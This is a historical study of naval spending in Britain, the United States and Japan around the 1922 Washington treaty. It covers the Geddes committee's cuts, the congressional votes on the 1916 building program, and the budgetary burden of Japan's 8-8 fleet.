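Britain's war fleet had 30 capital ships, none dating from before 1910, while by the Geddes committee's count the United States had 20 of the dreadnought type and Japan 10. The Admiralty had cited the weakness of the older British ships as a reason to build new ones, but the committee saw it as a reason to stop paying for so many crews, because no amount of upkeep would make the old ships a match for the new foreign ones in eight years' time. It suggested that the government move some into reserve and sell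 others, along with a proportion of the cruisers, destroyers and submarines that served with them.

The committee's largest proposal was to cut the navy's manpower. The Admiralty wanted 121,600 men for 1922–23. Its 1914 war plans had put 109,500 men in fighting ships, and its new plans called for 68,600, or 37 percent fewer. The committee accepted the new number and applied the same 37 percent cut to the auxiliary vessels, harbor ships and shore establishments. These had needed about 22,700 men in 1914, excluding the coastguard, so the committee allowed them 14,300. The Admiralty had assigned them more than 33,000 in 1921–22.

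With the coastguard and the boys in training, the total came to 88,400. The committee subtracted the officers' servants and recommended 86,600 men, 35,000 fewer than the Admiralty wanted. Horne later told Parliament that the committee had proposed 88,000, apparently using the earlier subtotal. The Admiralty quoted 86,600 in its February reply, which shows that the published report kept the lower number.

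The Evening Post's *Economy in the Navy* (1922) printed some of the smaller but embarrassing findings from the published report. The Admiralty planned to spend nearly £2 million on ammunition, although its stocks would last 20 years at the wartime rate of firing. Stewards and cooks for senior officers cost £733,000 a year, up from £255,000 in 1914. At the home commands, about 20 staff officers were paid £17,000 in total, and their retinue cost slightly more.

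The committee asked the navy to save £21 million, which would have cut its budget to about £60 million, the target the Cabinet had set in 1919 and the navy had never met. The committee identified only £14 million in savings and left the Admiralty to find the other £7 million.

### The Admiralty's public protest

The first two reports came out on 10 February 1922, four days after the Five-Power Treaty was signed. The Spectator (1922) puts their proposed cuts at £75 million, and a third report later brought the total to about £87 million.

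The Admiralty published its reply the same evening. Lee was at sea, returning from Washington, so Amery took responsibility, though the Evening Post's correspondent believed that Admiral Beatty, the professional head of the navy, had made the decision. Beatty reportedly argued that asking for permission would bring delay and probably a refusal. The memorandum was already being printed, and the Admiralty pressed the printers to finish in time.

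The Admiralty accused the Geddes committee of seriously misunderstanding how the navy worked. It said that the unspecified £7 million had no basis except a "general desire to obtain a striking result". The items the committee had not examined came to about £11 million, so finding £7 million there would have meant cutting them by more than 60 percent.

The *Daily Mail* accused the Admiralty of defying civilian control. Chamberlain, now leader of the House, told the Commons that members should have the memorandum as well as the report, and ordered it to be circulated as a parliamentary paper. On 16 February he admitted he had first read the memorandum in the newspapers, according to Hansard (1922), and said it did not represent the government's considered decision. The same day Horne read out a letter in which Geddes said his committee had checked its figures and could not find the alleged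 errors.

The Admiralty had the better argument about manpower. Amery explained in March that for every 1,000 sailors in warships, the navy needed about 600 more in training schools, in hospital, on leave or traveling to ships abroad. In 1914 the navy also had a huge reserve fleet, which it planned to man in wartime by emptying the schools, so on paper nearly everyone had a place in a fighting ship. After the war it scrapped most of the reserve fleet but still had to train its sailors. The committee compared the 1914 war plan with the post-war one and mistook the difference for idle men.

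Amery applied the committee's method to other navies. It gave Japan, which had no reserve fleet, a surplus of 33,000 men out of 82,000, and the United States a surplus of nearly 60,000. He also pointed out that Britain's surplus of 35,000 would have disappeared if the Admiralty had kept twenty or so old hulks at anchor and assigned crews to them on paper. He called it a "statistical delusion". Horne had already conceded most of the point. He found no mistake in the committee's arithmetic, but he told the Commons that its conclusion did not follow, because the war had shown how many uses a navy had for small craft.

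Still, within weeks of defending 121,600 men, the Admiralty agreed to manage with 98,000. Excluding the coastguard, it gave up 20,000 men, about three-fifths of what the committee had wanted. Only 2,700 of these came directly from scrapping ships under the treaty. The Admiralty found the rest by putting more ships in reserve, cutting the peacetime crews of capital ships by nearly 16 percent, keeping ships abroad for longer and reducing shore staffs. The committee had miscalculated, but the Admiralty had more room for cuts than it had admitted.

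### The sum for 1922–23

The final Estimates were £64.9 million. Chamberlain gave the exact figures in May, in answers that Hansard (1922) records, and they work out as follows:

| | £ |
|---|---|
| Provisional Estimates before the committee | 81,183,800 |
| Saved by stopping the four ships | −11,095,300 |
| Other savings | −8,259,600 |
| Extra cost of pensions and payments to departing men | +3,054,800 |
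| Final Estimates | 64,883,700 |

The Estimates therefore fell by £16.3 million, of which £11.1 million came from stopping the four ships. The other cuts saved only £5.2 million, or £8.3 million before deducting the cost of the departures, compared with the £21 million the committee had asked for. If the Cabinet had accepted all the committee's cuts and also stopped the ships, the navy would have had about £49 million, less than the £51.6 million in its 1914–15 Estimates.

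The New Zealand Herald (1922) had reported in late February that the approved figure was below £61 million. The cost of the departures probably explains most of the difference.

Amery credited even more of the savings to the Washington conference, which he said had produced or made possible £15.2 million of them. This included the £11.1 million for the ships, £250,000 for the crews of twelve older ships that the navy would now scrap, and £3.9 million of cuts in men, fuel, oil reserves, dockyards and ammunition. He said the Admiralty accepted these last cuts because the agreements had made an immediate war less likely. About £4.6 million of the savings, by his account, would have been possible without the conference. Nearly £3 million of this came from measures like those the committee had proposed, including the sale of yachts, the closing of signal stations, cuts in the dockyards and an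 end to cheap rail travel for sailors, and the other £1.6 million came from falling prices.

The Washington treaty accounted for between 57 percent of the gross savings, counting only the four ships, and more than three-quarters, on Amery's reckoning. The lower figure is safer, because crediting the treaty allowed Amery to announce deep cuts without conceding that the navy was wasteful, a charge he had spent much of his speech denying. The committee had also urged many of those cuts with no treaty in mind. McDonald suggests that the saving on the ships may have helped the Admiralty to accept other reductions. Chamberlain warned against separating the treaty's effect too sharply from the committee's, because the Cabinet had considered both when it settled the Estimates.

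Cancelling ships not yet begun saved £11.1 million at once, but cutting 20,000 men saved only about £1.3 million in the first year because they left gradually. The Admiralty set aside about £3 million for pensions and gratuities for these men and for discharged dockyard workers. It therefore expected to spend more on discharging people in 1922–23 than it saved on the sailors' pay and keep, although it would gain in later years.

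Part of the saving on the ships was only postponed spending. The treaty let Britain build two battleships of 35,000 tons in place of the four battle cruisers, and the Admiralty planned to start them early in 1923. The £11.1 million allows for the £721,000 it expected to spend on them that year. The two battleships would eventually cost roughly £7 million each, or £14 million together. The original four ships would have cost £30 million, so the lasting saving on construction was about £16 million.

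Other departments were also cut by much less than the committee had proposed. According to McDonald, the Cabinet accepted about £52 million of cuts instead of the committee's £87 million, plus another £12 million from the cancelled ships and smaller naval oil reserves. Education lost £6.5 million instead of the proposed £18 million. Even so, according to Hansard (1922), the estimates for all ordinary supply services fell from £665 million to £484 million in a year, partly because prices fell and war services ended.

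### The treaty and the Axe

Horne told the Commons on 1 March 1922 that the government could make its naval cuts "only because of the great achievements" at Washington (Hansard, 1922). He credited the conference with more than the saving on the ships, saying that without it, relations between the powers would have required Britain to spend more on its navy than it now proposed. Amery agreed that without the conference he would have been presenting the provisional Estimates almost unchanged.

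This is convincing for the four ships, because the government had approved them knowing that a conference was coming, and the contracts were in place. It is less convincing for the rest. By Amery's own figures, the Admiralty could have saved £4.6 million without any treaty, leaving Estimates of about £76.6 million. The committee had identified £14 million of savings that did not depend on a treaty. The conference changed how much risk ministers and admirals were willing to accept.

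The Axe cannot have produced the treaty. The United States sent its invitation before the committee existed. Hughes made his proposal in November, a month before the committee finished its draft, and the powers signed the treaty four days before the public saw the report. The committee had also refused to judge the four ships, the only British building project that the treaty stopped.

Both grew out of the same shortage of money. The slump had cut revenue by the time the Treasury sent out its circular in May 1921, and DesRosiers finds that many members of the Commons were by then unwilling to pay even for a One-Power Standard. Savings within the navy could not have solved that problem for long. The £14 million of savings that the committee specified was only slightly more than one year's spending on the first four ships, and the Admiralty expected to order more after them.

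## Congress and the American building program of 1916

The American government was richer than the British one and had far more ships under construction, but Congress had to approve the money for them every year. Between 1916 and 1921 Congress authorized sixteen capital ships, let a plan for sixteen more lapse, cut the navy's manpower and refused several times to halt construction. In July 1921 it funded the ships and requested a naval conference in the same law.

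### Why the ships needed a vote every year

An authorization is the law that permits the navy to build ships, and an appropriation is the yearly law that pays for them. Before 1921, Congress usually combined the two, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The Navy Department took its proposals for new ships to the House Naval Affairs Committee along with its ordinary estimates, and the committee put the ones it accepted into the annual naval bill.

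In 1916 Congress authorized three years of new ships at once. The program comprised nearly 200 vessels of all types and was expected to cost more than $500 million, but the act provided only $139 million for new construction in the first year. Beiriger (2017), in *Building a Navy 'Second to None'*, describes this sum as the first year of a three-year appropriation. The program's supporters did intend the rest of the money to follow, but one Congress could not compel the next to appropriate it.

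Congress could therefore stop a project, including a battleship, by refusing to fund it, without repealing the law that authorized it. In an early 1921 debate about a public work unrelated to the navy, a speaker complained that the Appropriations Committee was "in effect repealing" an earlier decision by refusing the money (Congressional Record, 1921). Senator Francis Warren, who chaired the Senate committee, replied that it had found 27 or 28 similar items and thought they should all wait until the next year.

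Congress could also control small sums through the yearly law. The naval act of July 1921 allowed the navy to spend no more than $750,000 from one fund on clerks, inspectors and messengers at its yards and stations (Statutes at Large, 1921).

### Debt, taxes and the slump

The federal debt grew from about $1.2 billion in 1914 to more than $25 billion in 1919. Proportionally, this was a much larger increase than Britain's, but from a very small base. At its peak the American debt was about a third of a year's national income, while Britain's was more than a year's. Foreign governments also owed the United States about $10 billion.

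The United States also balanced its budget quickly. It ran a surplus of about $300 million in the fiscal year that ended in June 1920 and about $500 million in the next. The navy spent some $650 million in that second year, or 13 percent of a federal budget of about $5.1 billion. In 1914 it had spent $140 million, which was 19 percent of a far smaller budget. Its share fell mainly because interest on the debt now cost about $1 billion a year.

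Taxpayers noticed their total tax bill more than the navy's share of it. The top income tax rate, 7 percent before the war, was still 73 percent in 1921. Companies paid an extra tax on their profits, and buyers paid special taxes on many ordinary goods. Then the post-war boom ended. Wholesale prices fell by more than a third between 1920 and 1921, about one worker in ten was unemployed, and federal revenue fell by about $1 billion in a year.

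The petitions that reached Congress at the end of April 1921, as the House was passing its naval bill, suggest what voters wanted instead of battleships. According to the Congressional Record, brewers asked Congress to end the tax on cereal beverages, the weak beer they could still sell under Prohibition. Bottlers protested against a 10 percent tax on soft drinks, and two Chicago petitioners against a 5 percent tax on musical instruments. Several Michigan business groups wanted money for former servicemen, and the Foreign Policy Association of Massachusetts wanted a smaller army.

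The government could still afford to build ships, since it could borrow easily and was paying off debt each year. But Congress could not use money spent on the navy to cut taxes or help veterans, and members had to explain that choice to voters. In November 1921, the month the Washington conference opened, Congress repealed the tax on excess profits.

### The "Little Navy" group and the act of 1916

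Some members of Congress had opposed battleships because of their cost well before the war debt existed. Svonavec's *The "Little Navy" Faction in the House of Representatives* follows a group of mostly Democratic congressmen who wanted to spend the money at home, stay out of foreign conflicts and set other countries an example of disarmament. In 1912 they persuaded House Democrats to oppose any new battleships that year, but the Senate restored one. Samuel Witherspoon called new capital ships "an inexcusable, unjustifiable, criminal waste of public funds". Walter Hensley of Missouri wanted to suspend their construction for a year. The House passed his resolution in December 1913, but the Senate never took it up.

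President Wilson at first asked for only modest additions to the fleet. After German submarines began sinking passenger ships, and with an election approaching, he proposed the large program in December 1915. Speaking in St. Louis two months later, he said the American navy ought to be "incomparably the greatest" in the world. Benjamin Tillman, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Naval Affairs Committee, was alarmed and asked him what he meant. According to Beiriger, Wilson called the phrase an indiscretion, and the official printed version of the speech had "most adequate" in place of "greatest".

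The plan nearly failed in the House. Claude Kitchin, the Democratic majority leader, feared that it would push other nations to arm and eventually burden taxpayers unreasonably. Lemuel Padgett, who chaired the House Naval Affairs Committee, called it an "ethereal dream" and thought it unwise, and perhaps illegal, to tie future Congresses to a multi-year program. With Hensley's help he replaced it with a one-year plan for five battle cruisers, 37 smaller vessels and no battleships. An attempt to restore the full program failed by six votes, according to Svonavec.

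The Senate then put the battleships back and shortened the schedule from five years to three. The battle of Jutland, fought while the House was debating, had given the supporters of big ships a new argument. Senators approved the larger bill by 71 to 8 in July 1916, and the House accepted it in August by 283 to 51. Most of the opposition came from the Midwest, the plains and the South, while almost all members from the two coasts voted for the ships.

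Hensley got a clause into the law that asked the president to call a conference after the war to settle disputes between nations and consider disarmament. If the nations reached an agreement, the president could suspend the 1916 building program.

William Borah, a Republican senator from Idaho, voted with the big-navy side in 1916. He feared that a weak navy would invite war. Irvine Lenroot, a Republican from Wisconsin, supported the program too. Five years later both men were trying to hold naval spending down.

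### The second program of 1918

The navy had expected to follow the first three-year program with another. In late 1918 Josephus Daniels, the navy secretary, asked Congress for ten more battleships and six more battle cruisers, and Wilson supported him. If Congress had agreed, it would have authorized 32 capital ships since 1916, more than Britain's entire war fleet of 1921.

Congress had not approved the second building program when Wilson went to the Paris peace conference, where the British objected strongly to it. In the spring of 1919 he gave it up but kept the program of 1916. Beiriger attributes the end of the second program to these negotiations rather than to a refusal by Congress. The navy had signed no contracts and laid no keels for it, so dropping it cost little.

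The war had delayed the 1916 program, and work remained slow after the Armistice because Congress voted less money than the navy wanted. The General Board, a panel of senior officers that advised the navy secretary, warned in 1919 and 1920 that the program was behind. By October 1921 only the battleship *Maryland* had entered service, and the six largest battleships and the six battle cruisers were far from ready to launch.

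### Daniels's request and Borah's resolution

In December 1920 Daniels asked the House Naval Affairs Committee for about $600 million for the next fiscal year. On the 14th, while Daniels was testifying, Borah introduced a Senate resolution asking the president to negotiate with Britain and Japan to halve naval building in all three countries for five years. The resolution would also have put Congress on record that the United States would make the cut if the others agreed, according to *Idaho Senator Urges Cut In*, a newspaper report of that day.

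Daniels told the committee that making such a deal with two or three nations would be "a blunder equal to a crime" because it would make the rest suspicious. Until there was a world agreement, he said, the United States should finish its ships. Century Ireland's *America increases naval expenditure while calling for worldwide disarmament* recounts that two weeks later he called on Harding, the president-elect, to hold an international conference on armaments.

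Borah's proposal to halve the building programs was a good way to save money, but it would have put the United States at a disadvantage to Britain. In December 1920 Britain had no capital ships on order, so it had almost nothing to halve. The United States and Japan would each have lost perhaps eight ships, and Britain would have kept its lead. The proposal also did not settle how large each fleet should be.

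In an editorial supporting him, the Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, asked why Daniels needed so much money when the war was over and the only two rival naval powers were willing to discuss limits. It concluded that the country wanted action on disarmament, and "if economy comes with it, so much the better".

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee began closed hearings on the resolution on 3 January 1921. The Morning Oregonian (1921) reported considerable support for bringing in France and Italy, which Borah opposed. On 20 January the committee approved an amended version that still named only Britain and Japan. The Evening Post's *Reduction of Programmes* (1921) reported that it called for a treaty to reduce the three countries' building programs over the next five years but no longer fixed the reduction at half. This made the resolution easier to support, because senators no longer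 had to decide how much to cut.

Borah also questioned whether battleships were worth buying. In January the Senate adopted another of his resolutions, which raised the possibility of suspending the program for six months while the navy's needs were studied. Supporters of the airplane and the submarine were making the same case against big ships as their counterparts in Britain. The General Board replied on 2 February that the battleship would remain the backbone of the fleet and that aircraft would mainly help it scout and aim. It again asked for two aircraft carriers to experiment with. Work on the capital ships continued.

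### The House bill of February 1921

The House passed its naval bill in the middle of February. The bill funded continued work on the 1916 program, which, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Naval Armaments* (1921), would make the American navy larger than Britain's. But it also cut the number of enlisted men by 29 percent, from 170,000 to 120,000.

President-elect Harding told Republican leaders in the Senate that he wanted adequate money for the navy and no material reduction in the building program. That month opponents blocked a vote on Borah's disarmament resolution. Senate leaders expected the resolution to die when the session ended, but they thought Harding, who was to take office on 4 March, would favor smaller navies if the other powers agreed, according to the Evening Post's *World's Navies* (1921).

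Borah and a small group of allied senators lacked the votes to defeat the naval bill, but they delayed it until the session ended on 4 March. The bill lapsed, and the new Congress had to start again. The shipyards could keep working because the existing appropriation ran until the end of June.

The failure later caused an argument about bookkeeping. In June the Republican leadership arranged to list the army and navy appropriations with those of the previous Congress. Pat Harrison, a Democratic senator from Mississippi, asked what the purpose was if not to charge the spending to someone else. Warren replied that the bills "should have passed during the last Congress" and that the list only showed the public one year's spending in one place (Congressional Record, 1921). Both men evidently thought that voters would look at the totals.

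### From $396 million to $410 million

The new House passed a second naval bill on 28 April by 217 votes to 15. It came to $396 million, a third less than Daniels had requested. Members first defeated every proposal for disarmament. Frank Mondell, the Republican leader, said that nothing should be done until other countries could not mistake American motives, and indicated that he was speaking for Harding. The administration feared that a careless approach would ruin the chance of an agreement, according to the Evening Post's *U.S. Appropriations* (1921).

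In the Senate, Borah and William King, a Democrat from Utah, led the opposition. By 16 May senators had not voted on any provision. According to the New Zealand Herald's *Naval Vote Blocked* (1921), Borah argued that the American navy wanted 20,000 more men than the British navy, although Britain had possessions all over the world. He was probably comparing unlike figures, because the British total included marines, whom Congress counted separately from its sailors.

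The main test vote was on the number of sailors. On 24 May the Senate voted 45 to 23 to keep 120,000 men, 20,000 more than the House had allowed. Lenroot put the cost of the extra men at $25–30 million a year, or between $1,250 and $1,500 each. The bill had by then grown to nearly $500 million, according to JFK+50's *Senate Test Vote Assures a "Great Navy"* (2021), which draws on the New York Tribune. The extra sailors therefore accounted for less than a third of the difference in cost between the House and Senate bills.

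Borah also argued that armaments were making the victors poorer. In September 1921 he warned that Germany might still dominate Europe's economy because the Allies had taken away its army and navy. The burden of armaments had been "forced from the backs of the German people", he wrote, and they could put their energy into farming and industry (Borah (1921), in *William E. Borah on the Necessity for Naval Disarmament, September 1921*). He believed that even a country that could afford a fleet would do better to spend the money elsewhere.

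In late May the Senate unanimously added Borah's request for a conference to the naval bill. After the vote, Joseph Kenworthy, a Liberal member of Parliament, asked Lloyd George to stop spending on new British warships until the result was clear. According to Hansard (1921), the prime minister replied that Britain had not yet received an invitation.

The House had rejected disarmament proposals in April, but by the end of June Harding no longer objected to the amendment, and the House accepted it by 330 to 4. The two houses settled on about $410 million for the navy. The Senate approved the final version of the bill by 43 to 7 on 6 July, as Voteview's *67th Congress > Senate > Vote 72* records. It became law on 12 July, twelve days into the fiscal year it was meant to cover.

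| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Daniels's request, December 1920 | about $600 million |
| House bill, April 1921 | $396 million |
| Senate bill, May 1921 | nearly $500 million |
| Final law, July 1921 | about $410 million |

The House won most of the argument over money. The final sum was about $14 million above the House bill and more than $80 million below the Senate's.

Almost everyone could vote for Borah's amendment because it did not cut funding for the ships. Supporters of a large navy could regard the unfinished vessels as something to bargain with, and opponents could hope that a conference would make the ships unnecessary. The near-unanimous votes show that Congress wanted an agreement with other countries, but not that it was ready to stop building without one.

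### What Congress cut and what it still paid for

Congress was most willing to cut what the navy had not yet started or could give up quickly. It let the second program disappear, was slow to provide the cruisers, long-range submarines and aircraft carriers that the General Board wanted, and sharply reduced the number of sailors. By Lenroot's figures, the cut of 50,000 men in the February bill would have saved $62 million to $75 million a year.

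Congress treated the capital ships differently. The House voted for them in February and April 1921, and the Senate in May and July. Borah had enough support to delay the bills but not to remove the ships from them. Much of the work was already under contract, and the $330 million spent on the unfinished ships by November equaled four-fifths of the year's naval appropriation. Canceling them would have wasted most of that money and left shipyard workers unemployed during a slump. Members who wanted to save money could avoid both problems by voting for fewer sailors.

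Congress could still slow construction by voting less money each year than the shipyards could use. This kept the yearly cost low without requiring anyone to vote against the program. It also meant the navy spent a long time paying for ships it could not yet use, while new designs made them less valuable.

### Would Congress have finished the ships?

Admiral William Pratt, one of the naval advisers at the Washington conference, argued in 1922 and 1923 that the United States had given up less than it seemed, because Congress would probably not have voted the money to complete the program. Later historians have made the same argument.

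Pratt was defending the treaty against other officers, most of whom hated it, so he had reason to make the sacrifice look small. In November 1921 Hughes had reason to make it look large, because he was offering to scrap the ships and needed the other delegations to believe they would be built. He told the conference that the powers could not abandon their programs "without heavy loss" and that the race would continue for as long as they could pay for it. The navy's General Board had written in October that these ships had brought Japan to the conference, and it wanted to finish them.

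In February 1921 Republican leaders in the Senate expected Harding to support a reduction only as part of a general agreement, and in April Mondell was still asking the House to wait. The Republican leaders had not publicly predicted that Congress would stop funding the building program.

Congress's actions after the treaty are the best evidence for Pratt's view. Total naval appropriations, including sums outside the yearly bill, fell from $540 million in fiscal year 1922 to $387 million in 1923 and $340 million in 1924. The number of enlisted men fell from about 119,000 in 1921 to 85,000 in 1929. The General Board had asked for sixteen large cruisers, but Congress authorized eight in 1924, and the navy had finished only two of those by 1930. Congress chose this slow pace, which the treaty did not require.

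Finding crews would also have been a problem. During the 1920s, the existing battleships took about a fifth of the navy's men, with roughly 950 on each ship. At that rate, sixteen more would have needed at least 15,000 sailors. The navy could have found them by laying up older battleships, but Congress was cutting manpower and would have had little reason to speed up construction of the new ones.

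This evidence is weaker than it looks. Under the treaty, Britain and Japan had also stopped building capital ships, which was partly why Congress could safely neglect the navy in the 1920s. Without an agreement, Japan would have continued with its 8-8 fleet and Britain with its four new ships, and supporters of the American program would have cited both in debates.

Congress did respond when members believed that a rival was getting ahead. In January 1923 the navy secretary, Edwin Denby, told a House committee that the British had altered most of their battleships so that the guns could fire farther. Congress voted $6.5 million in March to do the same to thirteen American ships. The next day the British ambassador protested that the report was false, and the navy eventually postponed the work. The 1924 cruisers also followed large cruiser programs in Japan and Britain. Since Congress voted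 money because of an inaccurate report about British guns, it would probably have responded to actual battleship building abroad.

The votes of 1921 support the same conclusion. Congress did not cancel the ships in any of them, even though they took place during the slump, with taxes high and a well-organized opposition in the Senate.

Without the treaty, the outcome would probably have differed from ship to ship. Three sisters of the *Maryland* were well advanced. The navy completed two of them even under the treaty, and would almost certainly have completed the third without it. The other twelve ships were much larger, and none had been launched. Congress could have finished some of them late and canceled others, especially if the bombing tests of July 1921, in which aircraft sank a former German battleship, had led more members to doubt the value of big ships.

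## What the 8-8 fleet cost Japan

Japan spent less on its navy than Britain or the United States, but its economy was much smaller. According to 小野 (Ono)'s study of Japanese military spending, *第1次大戦・シベリア出兵の戦費と大正期の軍事支出*, the American navy cost about $650 million in 1921, the British $330 million and the Japanese $240 million. These sums were about 0.9 percent of national product in the United States, 1.4 percent in Britain and 3.3 percent in Japan. Japan's share had been less than 2 percent in 1914.

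### Wartime profits and the crash of 1920

Before 1914 Japan usually paid more abroad than it received, its gold reserves were shrinking, and it still owed large foreign debts from its war with Russia in 1904–05. The First World War reversed this. Exports rose from 739 million yen in 1913 to 2,456 million in 1919. 井川 (Igawa), in *第3期 旧地方自治制度の発展（1909－1929年）*, puts economic growth from 1916 at more than 20 percent a year, which must include a good deal of inflation. By the end of 1919 Japan had become a creditor, with more than 1,500 million yen owed to it abroad, according to the Directory and Chronicle (1921), a yearbook for foreigners in East Asia.

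The war also cost Japan very little. Ono estimates that Japan spent 178 million yen fighting Germany, about 4 percent of a year's national product, while Britain spent nearly three years' worth of its own. At first the Japanese government could pay from its budget surplus. In 1918 it added a tax on excess profits, described by Yuichiro Sakamoto in 1914-1918-online. Companies paid 20 percent, and individuals 15 percent, on earnings more than a fifth above their earlier average.

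The government approved the full 8-8 plan while this money was still coming in. The budget for 1920–21 set out 863 million yen of special naval spending up to 1927, or about 108 million a year. Most of this must have come on top of programs already under way, because the navy's special budget for 1920 alone was 283 million yen. The army received its own program, worth 486 million yen over fourteen years. To pay for both, even at the height of the boom, the government had to raise taxes on incomes and liquor and temporarily stop setting money aside to repay its debt.

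Share prices collapsed in 1920. The excess-profits tax had ended the year before, and other tax revenue stopped growing. Japan was also keeping troops in Siberia, where it had joined the Allied intervention in the Russian civil war. Ono puts the cost of that expedition at 704 million yen, four times the cost of fighting Germany. The government borrowed much of the money, and from 1919 it sold war bonds with a face value of 463 million yen.

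The draft budget for 1921–22, which the cabinet settled in late 1920, shows how quickly the margin was disappearing. A dispatch from Tokyo, reprinted in New Zealand as *Japanese Budget* (1921), gave these figures:

- The departments asked for 1,800 million yen, and the cabinet cut this to 1,562 million.
- That was still 227 million more than the year before.
- The government expected about 1,397 million yen of revenue, including 30 million of "natural increase" in the middle of a slump.
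- It planned to cover the deficit of 163 million from an accumulated surplus of 228 million.

One year's deficit would therefore use up more than 70 percent of the savings left from the boom, leaving 65 million yen, too little to cover a second such deficit. The *Tokyo Asahi*, a leading newspaper, called the budget the worst the governing party had ever drawn up.

### The naval budget from 1914 to 1922

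Japan's budget separated ordinary spending, which recurred every year, from extraordinary spending on particular projects. The navy's ordinary spending was mainly on pay, fuel and upkeep, and most of its extraordinary spending was on new ships. The table follows the government's accounts up to 1921, with actual spending through 1919 and budgeted amounts after that. Figures are in millions of yen for fiscal years beginning in April.

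| | Ordinary | Extraordinary | Navy total | Navy's share of budget | Army and navy together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | 30 | 53 | 83 | 13% | 26% |
| 1915 | 39 | 45 | 84 | 14% | 31% |
| 1916 | 45 | 71 | 117 | 20% | 36% |
| 1917 | 49 | 114 | 162 | 22% | 39% |
| 1918 | 55 | 161 | 216 | 21% | 36% |
| 1919 | 58 | 258 | 316 | 27% | 46% |
| 1920 | 112 | 283 | 394 | 28% | 44% |
| 1921 | 145 | 357 | 502 | 32% | 48% |
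| 1922 | – | – | 394 | 27% | 44% |

The figures for 1922 come from a Dutch embassy note on the preliminary budget, summarized in *Japanese preliminary defence budget 1922-1923 reduced* (2022).

Published figures for the navy's 1921 budget differ because they come from different stages of the same budget. The draft of late 1920 gave the navy 493 million yen, the Dutch embassy reported 499 million, and the final budget came to 502 million. The roughly 484 million in some later accounts is probably what the navy actually spent. The navy's share is nearly the same whichever figure is used. Schencking, in *Making Waves*, a history of the navy's political rise, puts it at nearly 32 percent, the same as in the table.

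Naval spending grew sixfold in seven years, while the whole budget grew less than two and a half times. Ono finds that the navy's budget closely followed the number of capital ships under construction. Japan was building two ships with 16-inch guns in 1919 and five in 1921. The army's regular budget stayed a little above 200 million yen from 1919 onward, so the navy accounted for nearly all later growth in regular military spending.

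The navy's ordinary spending almost doubled in 1920, most likely because pay and prices rose. The army's ordinary budget rose by 61 percent in the same year, although it had no battleships to run. Shipbuilding does not explain the navy's increase, which would have happened with or without the 8-8 plan.

### The claim that armaments took half

Newspapers abroad reported in March 1921 that Japan was spending half its national revenue on armaments. The army and navy together took 48 percent of the general budget, and the navy alone took just under a third. The Auckland Star's *Japan's Big Fleet* (1921) printed the report under a headline about the navy alone, which could easily lead readers to think the fleet took half.

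Sanji Muto, the president of a Japanese trade association, made a larger mistake in an interview that month. *Naval Policy* (1921) quoted him as saying that Japan would spend half its national income on armaments, and the United States a tenth. By Ono's figures, military spending was about 6 percent of national product in Japan and 3 percent in the United States. Muto had evidently confused the nation's income with the government's.

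Even the figure of 48 percent leaves out much of what the state spent. The economist Ogawa Gotaro (1921), in *大正十年度の豫算を讀む* ("Reading the 1921 Budget"), answered critics who complained that armaments took half of all spending and all tax revenue. He added in the government's 36 special accounts, which lay outside the general budget and covered the railways, the colonies, the universities and other purposes. He also removed double counting. When the navy bought gunpowder from a state factory, for example, he counted the factory's costs but not the sale. Total spending came to about 3,000 million yen, nearly twice the general budget, and the military share fell to about a quarter. Railways, post, telegraphs and telephones cost about as much as the armed forces.

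Ogawa's total is useful for comparing Japan with other countries, but it makes the military burden look lighter than it was because it includes spending by railways and state monopolies, which earned much of the money they spent. The general budget is a better measure of the fleet's burden on taxpayers. In 1921, taxes were expected to bring in 752 million yen, and the army and navy were to spend 765 million.

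### The permanent cost of sixteen modern ships

The most expensive feature of the 8-8 plan was its eight-year age limit, which required two new ships a year for as long as the policy lasted. The *Nagato*, the first of the sixteen, entered service in November 1920 and would have reached the limit in 1928. If her replacement took three years to build, the navy would have had to start it in 1925, two years before the building program was due to end.

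A rough calculation gives the yearly cost of keeping such a fleet. It rests on four assumptions:

- Each new capital ship costs as much as the British *Hood*, about £6 million. The *Hood* was about the same size as the average new Japanese ship of 1921.
- One pound is worth about ten yen, so each ship costs 60 million yen.
- The navy goes on building smaller ships at the rate in its 1922 budget.
- Ordinary spending stays at its 1921 level.

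| | Million yen a year |
|---|---|
| Two new capital ships | 120 |
| Cruisers, destroyers, submarines and auxiliaries | 105 |
| Pay, fuel and upkeep | 145 |
| Total | 370 |

The total equals 23 percent of the general budget for 1921. It is less than the navy's budget that year but more than four times what the navy spent in 1914, and the expense would have continued indefinitely.

Most of the likely errors in this estimate would make it too low. Britain expected to pay nearly £30 million for its four new ships of 1921. At that price, two ships a year would have cost Japan about 150 million yen, which would bring the total to 400 million. The ordinary budget of 1921 paid for a fleet with only one of the sixteen new ships in service, and the later ones would have needed larger crews and more fuel than the old ships they replaced. The estimate also leaves out new docks, bases and fuel stocks.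 Ono reports that Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister in charge of the plan, admitted there was no prospect of providing the facilities and fuel to operate the ships. Falling prices and wages lower than those in British shipyards would have reduced the cost.

The age limit accounts for much of this cost. If the navy had kept each ship for twenty years, as the treaty later required, replacing sixteen ships would have cost about 48 million yen a year instead of 120 million. The treaty also reduced the number of ships. Replacing nine ships over twenty years, at the £7 million that Britain paid for a new battleship in the mid-1920s, would have cost about 32 million yen a year.

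### The Diet and the budget of 1921

Ozaki Yukio, a former minister, gave the Diet a chance to object to the plan in February 1921, when he proposed a naval agreement with Britain and the United States and a reduction of armies under the League of Nations. The house rejected his resolution by 225 votes to 38, according to the Otago Witness' *Limitation of Armaments* (1921). Most of the opposition voted with the government.

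In late March both houses passed the budget without a recorded vote. They attached a resolution warning that public discipline was getting worse because people found it harder to make a living. The Diet therefore noticed the slump but did not connect it with the largest item in the budget.

There was more criticism outside the Diet. Muto warned that Japan would make an enemy of the whole world if it kept expanding its navy. Kato denied that he was competing with the United States and called the 8-8 fleet "not necessarily irreducible". He added that he would gladly cooperate in an international conference.

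The government's other spending helps explain why so few members objected. The prime minister, Hara Takashi, led the Seiyukai party, which favored an active state. His 1920–21 budget included money for railways, ports, roads and schools as well as the ships, so members who wanted public works for their districts had a reason to accept the whole budget. Schencking also stresses the navy's own political work, which included alliances with parties, naval pageants and propaganda campaigns.

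This arrangement worked only while the budget was growing. The cabinet had already had to cut 238 million yen from the departments' requests for 1921–22. The Foreign Ministry lost the money for several new legations, and the Education Ministry received only 56 million yen, about a ninth of what the navy got. However, much of Japan's spending on schools came from local governments. Ogawa estimated that national and local education spending totaled about 300 million yen, or 40 percent of the military budget.

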